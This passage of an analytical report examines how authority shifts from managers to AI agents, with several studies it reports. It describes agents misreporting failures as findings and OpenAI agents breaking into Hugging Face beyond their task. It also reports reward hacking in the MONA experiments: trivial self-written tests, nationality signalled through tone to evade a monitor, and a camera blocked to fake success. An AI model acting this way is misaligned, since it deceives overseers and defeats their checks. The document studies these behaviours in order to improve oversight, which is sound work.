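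The agent therefore has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$. Suppose $e = 0.9$, and the principal becomes so busy that $E$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1:

| Who decides? | $E = 0.6$ | $E = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 60% | 10% |
| The agent | 36% | 81% |
| Nobody, because neither is informed | 4% | 9% |

The principal has the same right to refuse in both columns. How much she loses depends on how far the agent's wishes differ from hers. Let $B$ be the profit from her favourite project, and $\alpha$ the fraction of it that she gets on average when the agent chooses. Before the cost of investigating, she expects a profit of

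$$\bigl(E + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\bigr)B.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the fall in $E$ reduces this from $0.85B$ to $0.67B$. If the agent always wanted what she wants, the same fall in $E$ would reduce this only from $0.96B$ to $0.91B$.

The same formula explains why good agents get less supervision. The principal gains $(1-\alpha e)B$ from being informed instead of uninformed. If $\alpha = 0.9$ and the agent improves from $e = 0.5$ to $e = 0.9$, that gain falls from $0.55B$ to $0.19B$. A sensible principal will then investigate less and the agent will decide more often, so an agent can gain real authority just by being good at the job.

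Aghion and Tirole also find that the principal approves more proposals without examining them when decisions are urgent, as they are in algorithmic trading, or when she has many subordinates.

### Which assumptions fail for AI?

The model's assumption about effort fits AI worst. A human subordinate has less reason to prepare a proposal if the boss will probably overrule it, so in the model a busy boss gets more initiative from her staff. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give the boss more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. But there is no obvious reason for an AI agent to research vendors less carefully because a manager keeps rejecting its proposals. If the agent's effort $e$ stays the same whatever the manager does, a manager who supervises less saves time but loses control without gaining any initiative.

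As Baum and colleagues point out, incentives such as bonuses don't suit an AI agent, but its tendencies may still differ from what the manager wants. So $\alpha$ can be less than one.

In the model, an agent who has learned nothing says so, but AI agents often don't. The programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far too confident in their own work. If an agent always recommends something and an uninformed manager always approves it, the agent decides with probability $1-E$. With $E = 0.1$, that is 90% instead of 81%, and the extra nine percentage points are cases in which the agent is guessing.

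The principal in the model also knows when she is uninformed. Real supervisors may not, since most people who missed errors in the Python study were confident in their answers. A supervisor who doesn't realize she is uninformed may believe she is making a decision that the agent has in effect made.

Finally, the basic model assumes that the agent's favourite project won't leave the principal worse off than doing nothing, which is why she approves it without understanding it. That is a poor assumption when the agent asks to delete the only copy of the boiler company's customer records. A manager who doesn't understand a request like that should refuse it.

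The model is therefore a poor guide to how many agents one person should supervise, but its main idea, that control depends on information, still applies to AI. It may apply even more strongly, because much of what a manager knows about an agent's work comes from the agent.

### The agent chooses what the person sees

Suppose 20 vendors could host the boiler company's records, and the agent gives the manager a shortlist of three. The manager may compare those three carefully, but the agent has already rejected the other 17. If it ranked vendors by price, while the manager cares most about whether a vendor will survive for five years, the shortlist may omit the best vendor. A random shortlist would include the best vendor 15% of the time. The agent's list is probably much better than a random one, but the manager can't tell how much better by reading it.

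Agents have given people misleading accounts of their work. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra presented failures it had caused as a key finding. Richard and colleagues raise a related concern about military agents that choose their own sources.

There is much less evidence about how often this changes a strategic decision. To measure it, researchers would have to give one group of managers an agent's shortlist and another the full information, then compare their choices. None of the oversight studies described above did this.

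### Small steps add up to a commitment

Aghion and Tirole also consider an agent who can start a project without approval and a principal who can stop it later, but only at a loss. The principal stops the project only if she would lose more by letting it continue. They treat the loss from stopping as fixed, but on a long task it usually grows as the work accumulates.

For example, the boiler company's agent might begin with vendor A because A offers a free trial. Vendor B would save the company $3,000 over the life of the contract, but each day of work on A's system would cost $400 to redo for B. After five days, switching would cost $2,000, which is still less than the saving. After eight days it would cost $3,200, so a manager who discovered B only then would be right to stay with A.

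No single day's work commits the company to A, and the agent never asks the manager to choose a vendor. By the time the contract arrives, signing it is the sensible decision. The manager formally makes the strategic decision, but the agent has already settled it by starting with A.

A strategy can also emerge from actions that nobody planned as a strategy. In *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, Mintzberg and Waters (1985) describe a continuum from deliberate strategies, which an organisation plans and then carries out, to emergent strategies, which are patterns in its actions that nobody intended. They argue that real strategies lie between the two, and place eight types from their research along the continuum.

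Suppose the boiler company later lets an agent book its repairs. The agent offers the earliest appointments to customers with complete records, because those visits take less preparation. Most of these customers are recent and have new boilers. After a year, many owners of old boilers have switched to other companies, and the company has become a specialist in new ones. A manager who checked individual bookings would find nothing wrong with any of them.

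This is not necessarily bad, as new boilers may be more profitable. Companies often leave room for such discoveries. *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, describes headquarters setting principles, targets and budgets while managers lower down adapt and experiment. But somebody at the boiler company has to notice the pattern and decide whether to keep it, or the booking agent will have chosen the company's customers.

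Emergent strategy is well established in research on human organisations, but there is less direct evidence that AI agents produce it. The conflicting technical decisions that a developer described to Dhanorkar and colleagues show that an agent made consequential choices as it worked, but not that a strategy emerged from them.

Research is a likely place for delegated steps to decide the strategy. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. It reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choices with researchers' at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This improvement is a good reason to delegate more of these choices, but the figures concern single steps, so they don't show whether a long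 series of Claude's choices would take a project where its researchers want it to go.

### The agent fills gaps in its instructions

The boiler company's manager told the agent to keep the business running during the migration. That could mean customers must always be able to book online, or that a day of telephone bookings would be acceptable. The agent has to pick an interpretation, and its choice determines how much disruption the company accepts. If the agent writes "one day of telephone bookings" into its plan, the manager may assume this is technically necessary and not realise that the agent chose it.

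This mechanism is better documented than how whole strategies emerge. Anthropic's early test of auto mode used real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and Pochampally's models asked less often once they were doing the work themselves.

Neither result shows how often agents fill gaps badly in ordinary work. A manager will be glad the agent filled most gaps, since a person who had to specify everything might as well do the job. A gap matters when two reasonable readings of the instructions lead to very different outcomes.

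Agents can also take authority that no reasonable reading of their instructions gives them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later investigated the incident.

### One person supervises too many agents

Suppose a manager has five hours a week to study agents' proposals and needs half an hour to form an independent view of each one. The manager can then study ten a week. That is half of the proposals if ten agents each bring two a week, but only one in eight if 40 agents do.

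The manager works as hard as before but signs four times as many decisions, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms $E$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125. If $e$ is 0.9, the chance that the agent effectively decides a given proposal rises from 45% to 79%. Because there are also more proposals, the number agents decide rises from nine a week to 63.

Approval fatigue could lower $E$ further. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a single agent's requests piled up, and supervising several agents could make this worse.

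Anthropic's operations show how large the problem can become. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's research and engineering. People review only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitors flag, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

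Software has taken over much of the checking. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, the agents made more than a billion decisions that August. A monitor that checks actions before they run blocked about one in 47,000. The monitor screens for dangerous actions, so it would probably allow a harmless experiment that took the research in a direction nobody had chosen.

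The figures show that people at Anthropic cannot examine most of what its agents do, but this doesn't prove that people have lost control of the company's research. A few researchers could set its direction well without reading any transcripts, as long as they received accurate reports of the results.

### What "led" means in Anthropic's 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures that other AI companies could also publish.

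The word "led" comes from a scale Epoch AI developed, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy. According to IT之家, AI leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

To produce the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

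By definition, a person still gives the high-level instruction for work that Claude leads, so the 26% figure does not mean that Claude chose that share of Anthropic's research strategy. The scale also does not measure how well the supervisor understands the work. A researcher who questions every important result and one who approves them all unread would both count as supervising work led by Claude. In the model's terms, $E$ is high for the first and close to zero for the second.

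The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how quickly the work changed. If many tasks in February were just short of the threshold for "led", a modest improvement in Claude would have moved them all across it. Anthropic's own model also assigned the ratings, so a systematic error could make the share too high or too low.

METR, an outside organization, is more cautious about Claude's role after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. But according to a summary by Globaia, AI mostly helps by assisting researchers. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions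 on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Still, METR's conclusion fits Anthropic's figures, since Claude can lead a quarter of the work while people keep the parts that matter most.

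### Could whole societies lose control this way?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. People would keep their votes and legal rights, but these would have less effect.

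On this account, people could lose influence without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. Each decision to replace a person with AI makes sense to whoever makes it, and a company or country that refuses may fall behind its competitors. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in others. For instance, companies that need few workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that taxes AI profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they regard as an existential catastrophe.

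One objection is that people could use AI to defend themselves. A trustworthy AI adviser could warn voters that they were losing influence and help them organise while they still had some. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would raise $E$. The objection is strong if AI reliably serves its users, but knowing about a problem may not be enough to solve it. A company that understands the danger may still replace its staff if it expects every rival to do so.

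People may also be able to keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners have a lot of influence in many democracies, although most no longer work. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, even though oil gives its government a large income that doesn't depend on taxing wages. These examples are encouraging, but in both cases the rest of the population still works, and people still run the government, the courts and the army.

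Another objection is that some people would still own and direct the AI. A small group, rather than machines, might then hold power over everyone else. That could be just as bad for most people, but it would call for different remedies, such as limits on how much AI one company may control.

No society has gone through such a change, so the larger claim rests on argument rather than observation. Evidence from companies supports parts of it, such as the decline in scrutiny as approvals accumulate, but not the claim that the loss would be permanent. A manager who has lost real authority over a decision can often regain it by studying the alternatives for an afternoon. Gradual disempowerment would require this to become impossible or impractical across most of society at once.

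## Can AI be trained or required to leave long-range planning to people?

Developers can train an AI agent to look only one step ahead and to rely on an overseer's judgement about everything after that. In small experiments, this kept agents from learning harmful plans that agents learned under ordinary training. This method also rules out good plans that the overseer wouldn't recognise as good, so companies that compete on performance have a reason to avoid it. Some researchers therefore want governments to ban the most capable long-range planners.

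### Why ordinary training can teach plans nobody understands

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many ways of doing a task and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. An action usually gets credit for everything that follows it, so a chess program can learn to sacrifice its queen for a win 20 moves later without anybody explaining why the sacrifice works. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that top players thought was a blunder, and they understood that it was brilliant only after the game.

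This is harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly. In most jobs, the reward only approximates what people want. An agent is "reward hacking" when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Someone who checks each step separately may find nothing wrong.

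For example, the boiler company's agent might write the tests for its own migration and then move the records. If developers had trained it on final test scores, it could have learned to write tests that are valid but weak, such as ones that only count the records, because weak tests are easier to pass later.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Suppose the agent is in situation $s_i$ and can take action $a_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

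$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The first term is the reward for this action. The second is the expected total of all later rewards, up to the end of the task at step $T$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give distant rewards less weight. MONA drops the second term and favours the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

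Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, and the software records what it does.
2. The software splits the record into single actions.
3. The overseer, which can be a person, a formula or another AI model, scores how useful each action looks, ignoring what actually happened next.
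4. Training makes an action more likely if its immediate reward plus the overseer's score is high.

The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on their correctness, not on how much of the problem they cover, and counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose ten varied tests and ten copies of one easy test both score 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code would pass 60% of the varied tests but all of the copies.

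| | Varied tests | Ten copies of an easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reward for the code | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| What ordinary training compares when the model writes tests | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| What MONA compares when the model writes tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the copies. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them, even though the overseer never thought to check for copies.

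### What happened in the experiments

The real results followed this pattern. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good tests that neither model had written. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

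In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each decision scored 1 if right and -1 if wrong, so the best average score without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

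The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. Its summary for a Welsh applicant mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but its summary for an English applicant with identical finances mentioned "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

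The monitor didn't cause the secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. They think the original model already tended to avoid the subject.

The third experiment used a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. With MONA, it pushed in only one. MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned to cheat. The agent cheated more often as training added up rewards over more steps.

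*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up this last experiment. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA with a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had barely learned how to do the task or how to cheat. The result is therefore very weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

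All of these tests are small. The tasks for language models had only two steps each, while an agent working for two weeks takes thousands.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA plays ideally if the overseer forecasts as an ideal player would, and does at least as well as an expert if the overseer forecasts as that expert would. But no real overseer is perfect. An expert watching AlphaGo would probably have given its famous move a low score, so MONA would have trained the program not to play it.

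MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and any agent can flatter its overseer. So each step should be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

The forecast also has to be a prediction, not a measured result. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scored the summary by the result. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. This conflicts with the usual advice for reviewing finished work, where a measured result is much better evidence than an opinion. When the result also trains the agent, the agent can learn to manipulate the measurement.

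Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for AI whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. Even when used as intended, MONA would remove only one incentive for long-term planning, since a model might acquire long-term aims in some other way.

### Approval, process and bounded services

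The idea of rewarding what an overseer approves of is older than MONA. *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, described an agent that estimates how highly a person would rate each action after long thought, then takes the highest-rated one. If the person rated carelessly, Christiano expected the agent to do mediocre work, which is much safer than pursuing a wrong goal with great skill.

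But the ratings have to reflect the stakes. Suppose the person rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. An agent that estimates a 1% chance of a bridge collapsing will drive across it, because crossing is still probably the best action. As with MONA, the person's judgement also limits the agent's decisions. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving both together.

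*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, makes a similar case for supervising an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, although nobody had seen an identical telescope succeed. Similarly, a developer could train an AI business adviser to imitate decisions that look good to a well-informed person before the results are known, instead of rewarding it for later profits. Ought prefers this approach because the results of long-range decisions arrive too late to train on, and because an AI can learn to game whatever measure of them is used.

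The MONA experiments show that supervising the process is not enough if training also rewards the outcome. The models with ordinary training also received a reward for each step, but they cheated because later rewards counted too.

Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" would divide work among many systems with narrow roles. Ought places this between the two approaches because each service has a clearly defined job but learns from its results. At the boiler company, one service could compare vendors and another could convert records, while the manager coordinated them. No service would need a plan for the whole migration. But coordinating them takes the manager's time, and the company could save that time by putting one agent in charge of them all.

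### Can people with short-horizon AI keep up?

Leaving long-range planning to people would sacrifice little if AI had no great advantage at it. Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that this is likely in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. They expect AI to surpass people at engineering but doubt that the AI chief executive would be much better than the human one.

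A short-term goal here is roughly one whose product people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence before trying it.

They mainly argue that the distant future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. For example, advanced weather models forecast the next few days far better than simple ones, but the advantage disappears further ahead. They also cite the army test scores of Swedish men as evidence. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors, who earned a third as much, scored 1.2 above.

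These data support their case less than they seem to. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average, so scores rose with the size of the company. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long plans are hard to learn. If every step carries a small risk of a dead end, as in Ord's model, an agent rarely completes a very long task, so it has few successes to learn from. They see no reason why an AI with short-term training should develop long-term goals.

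One reply is that a long-term planner doesn't need to predict the distant future. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so an AI could gain a lasting advantage by accumulating them. Another is that an AI with a hidden long-term goal might perform well on every short task to avoid being changed, so short-term training would not remove the goal. Barak and Edelman accept that training could produce long-term goals by accident, but think preventing this would be easier than aligning an AI built to have them.

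Since 2022, some of their premises have held up better than others. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings, which is no longer true. Developers now use it to train language models over many steps, and the best agents finish software tasks that take a person a week. Dead ends still make long plans harder to learn, but better agents make fewer mistakes. If the risk of failure at each step falls to a tenth of what it was, an agent can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

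Their expectation that AI would be strongest where people can judge the product has held up very well. AI has solved famous mathematical problems but still does worse at open-ended work. The claim about chief executives remains largely untested, because a fair test would take years and capable agents are too new. Anthropic found that Claude increasingly agrees with researchers about what to do next. This is some evidence against a permanent human advantage, although it concerns single steps.

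Barak and Edelman also discussed an AI programmer that writes its own tests. They thought there was no basis for worrying that the AI would write a bad test now to get more reward later, because its training would reward each task separately. MONA supports this reasoning, since the model that learned from each step separately did not cheat. But the model that learned from both steps together did cheat, and companies that sell agents for long tasks have a strong reason to train them that way.

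Even if people choose strategies as well as AI does, competition may push firms to leave the choice to AI because people take longer to make it.

### Should governments ban long-term planning agents?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They worry that an agent that plans well enough would have an incentive to deceive people or take control away from them, because people can withhold the reward it is trying to maximise. They argue that long-term planners in general have a similar incentive.

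Cohen and colleagues think the tests a regulator would normally require before a product is sold are unlikely to reveal this danger. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains that an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it ends, or behave well until a date by which the developer will have released it. Giving the agent more freedom would make the test more realistic but also more dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation.

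This argument about testing is the strongest part of the proposal. Defining what to ban is much harder. A limit on how long an agent runs would cover one that spends two weeks sorting photographs, which takes little planning. A limit on METR's time horizon would restrict agents that can do difficult work, whether or not they plan far ahead. A ban on training with long-delayed rewards would be more precise, but it would miss a model that learned one step at a time but can plan for weeks when software gives it a memory and keeps it running. If tests can't be trusted, regulators also lack a good way to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable".

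Enforcement would be difficult for similar reasons. Governments can monitor large purchases of computer chips, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* points out that limits on the computing power used in training can miss agents that become more capable by using more of it while they run. The paper proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate instead. That would target the danger more directly, but regulators would have to monitor many users as well as a few developers. To check how a company trains its models, regulators would need access to its code and records, which the company would fear could leak to competitors.

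Competition is the most serious obstacle. If Barak and Edelman are right that people with short-horizon AI would do nearly as well as AI that plans long-term, a country could ban long-term AI planners and lose little. If they are wrong, the ban would prevent far more harm, but every government and company would also have more to gain from breaking it. A ban by one country would then mostly move the work elsewhere, so an effective ban would need an agreement that included every country able to build such agents.

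### Can short-horizon training survive demand for agents that work for days?

An agent trained with MONA could work for days by taking one approved step after another, even if its training never rewarded a plan that long. Supplying the approval is difficult. If a two-week task involves 5,000 actions and the agent practises on 10,000 such tasks, the overseer has to score 50 million actions. Grouping the actions into steps of 50 reduces this to a million scores, but gives the agent more opportunity to cheat within a step. People tire quickly and can't make that many careful judgements, so another AI model would have to do most of the scoring. Heath's experiment is an early attempt at this, and it leaves the main question open.

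Companies also have the easier option of training agents directly on results. Ought observes that a developer can almost always improve a system on a given measure by training the whole system on that measure. Developers first built vision and language systems from understandable parts, then replaced them with single networks because these worked much better. The same will probably happen with agents wherever results arrive quickly. A company that can test a week of an agent's programming will train on the test results, because an agent trained on a person's forecasts would usually score lower.

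Strategic decisions are different because their results arrive slowly. Developers can't wait five years to see whether each database vendor survives before training an agent, so they will have to keep relying on someone's opinion of the choice. Short-horizon training may therefore last longest for the decisions that people most want to keep for themselves. But the model that recommends a vendor will usually be the same one that learned to program, and it might carry over habits from that training.

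Without a law or a serious accident, short-horizon training is unlikely to remain the main method for agents that work for days. A partial version has a better chance. Developers could reward outcomes over a limited number of steps, or never reward an agent for later success in the steps where it writes its own tests or reports to its monitor. This would sacrifice much less performance and remove the incentive behind the cheating in the programming and loan experiments.

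## How should checks be spaced and placed on a long task?

An agent that works for days needs somebody to check its work along the way, regardless of how it was trained. Regular reviews are a good way to limit errors that can be fixed by redoing some work. They don't protect against a permanent deletion between two reviews, so a company also has to decide which actions must wait for a check.

### How often should somebody review the work?

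Engineers faced a simpler version of this problem with computers that ran one calculation for days. A crash destroyed all the work since the last saved copy, but saving a copy also took time. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives a formula for the best interval between copies. People have used it for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

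The same reasoning works for reviews of an agent. Let $c$ be the length of a review in hours, $T$ the hours of work between reviews, and $\lambda$ the number of serious errors the agent makes per hour of work. Reviews take $c/T$ hours for each hour of work. On average an error happens halfway through an interval, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) points out for crashes, so the agent has to redo $T/2$ hours of work. The time lost per hour of work is therefore

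$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2},$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}.$$

If the risk of failure is constant, as in Ord's model, an agent with a 50% time horizon of $h$ has $\lambda = \ln 2/h$. With a 15-minute review, this gives:

| 50% time horizon | Best interval between reviews | Time lost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.85 hours | 35 minutes |
| 16 hours | 3.4 hours | 9 minutes |
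| 40 hours | 5.4 hours | 6 minutes |

Because of the square root, an agent with 40 times the horizon can work only about six times as long between reviews.

These intervals are illustrative and shouldn't be used as a timetable. Time horizons are measured in human working time, so an agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish 3.4 hours of work in 51 minutes. The formula also treats an hour of the manager's time as worth the same as an hour of the agent's work. If the manager's hour is worth ten times as much, the interval for a 16-hour horizon rises to nearly 11 hours.

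A moderate error in the estimated horizon matters little. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the company reviews too rarely but loses only about 6% more time than it would with the best interval. A large error is much worse. If the horizon on the company's own work were 33 times shorter than the estimate, the gap Naam found at OpenAI, the best interval would be about 35 minutes instead of 3.4 hours.

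### When reviewers miss errors

A crash is obvious, but a reviewer can look straight at an agent's error and miss it. Suppose each review has an independent probability $d$ of catching an error that is already there. The best interval then becomes

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda\,(2/d-1)}}.$$

People in the Python study fixed 39% of hidden errors. At that rate ($d = 0.39$) and with a 16-hour horizon, the interval between checks falls from 3.4 hours to 1.7, and the time lost doubles to 18 minutes per hour of work. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate ($d = 0.136$) the interval falls to 55 minutes.

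Reviewing more often may be the wrong response, though, because people catch less as they tire. The boiler company would probably gain more by making each review better. Suppose its agent has wrongly merged 1% of customers. A reviewer who checks 100 random records has a 63% chance of seeing at least one wrong merge. The chance is much higher if the reviewer instead checks 100 customers who share an email address with somebody else.

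Missed errors also spoil the saved copies. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), a paper on scientific computing, notes that when an error is found late, it is often impossible to know when it occurred or which copy is still valid. If the boiler company keeps only last night's backup and the bad merges happened last week, the backup contains them too.

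Saved copies should therefore go back further than the last review. They can be more frequent than reviews, since saving one usually takes none of the manager's time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) proves that a delay in detecting errors barely changes the best interval between copies, as long as somebody can trace each error to its source and the computer has room for all the copies.

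### When errors are permanent or come in clusters

The formula counts an error only as lost time, so it doesn't account for permanent losses. Even a review every ten minutes would be very unlikely to catch the agent in the second it takes to delete the old database.

Other errors take less work to fix than the formula implies. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes software that restarts only the tasks affected by a failure, and says it is an open question whether Young's formula is accurate for such software. Similarly, if a bad rule has damaged 200 records, the agent can convert only those 200 again.

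Failure rates also change from run to run and from step to step. *Cadence* (2026) had a second AI model inspect an AI agent's work at fixed intervals on 300 programming tasks. Without inspection, the agent had solved 145 of them and failed 155. The best interval differed between the two groups, but a supervisor doesn't know at the start which group a task belongs to.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) give each step its own probability of success. They first watched eight people use agents and found that people commonly confirm the result, diagnose what went wrong, correct the agent and wait while it redoes the work. Their software estimates how long each of these parts takes, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total time. If conditions change or the agent makes a new plan, the software can recalculate the schedule.

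In a test with 48 people, these checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with simulated agents whose speed and accuracy the researchers had fixed. This is good evidence that waiting until the end to check wastes time on short tasks with clear right answers. It is weaker evidence about two weeks of work, partly because the model assumes that all earlier steps are correct once somebody approves a step.

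### Should reviews come early?

A reviewer who rereads the whole work at each review has more to read as it grows. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that if the number of reviews is fixed and each takes more effort than the one before, the gaps between them should never shrink. The proof also assumes that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works without a review. If reviews take no effort, the best gaps are nearly equal.

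Researchers tested different ways to schedule three reviews across a ten-stage task. In 40 tasks, an agent wrote the related-work section of a research paper. In another ten, it built a web page. AI models played the human reviewer and scored the results out of ten.

| Stages reviewed | Research paper | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
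| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Having reviews at all made the largest difference. On the research papers, the five schedules scored too similarly to tell apart, but reviewing at stages 7, 8 and 9 meant reading 60% more text than reviewing at stages 1, 4 and 9. The benefit of early reviews is therefore mostly that they save the reviewer time. There is some evidence from the web pages that early reviews also improve the result, but the sample was only ten pages.

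Luo and Ding's theory does not cover irreversible actions. If the burden of reviewing rises steeply enough, the theory implies that every review should come at the start, which would be bad advice for a migration that ends with a deletion.

### What does each kind of check catch?

Spacing matters less if each check comes just before the decision it is meant to catch. The six available kinds of check each have a different weakness.

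| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of plans | Wrong goals and dangerous combinations of steps | Departures from the plan and details it leaves out | Careful reading before work starts |
| Operating limits | Actions outside the limits, however fast | Harmful actions inside them | Time to set and update them, and some blocked work |
| Mandatory stops before irreversible acts | Permanent losses that somebody foresaw | Acts nobody listed and commitments that build up slowly | Delay while the agent waits |
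| Automated review of single actions | Most plainly dangerous commands | Harmless-looking steps in a bad direction | Computing and false alarms |
| Triggers for escalation | Unusual events, such as a jump in merged records | Errors that look normal | Interruptions |
| Authority that expires | Use of a permission after the need for it has passed | Misuse before it expires | Renewals when work overruns |

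A manager can approve a long plan one stage at a time. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that improves the models behind online advertising in five stages. At the end of each stage, an engineer can approve the next one, ask for changes or end the session. These checks limit the damage from any one decision, and the engineer can use each stage's results to judge the plan for the next.

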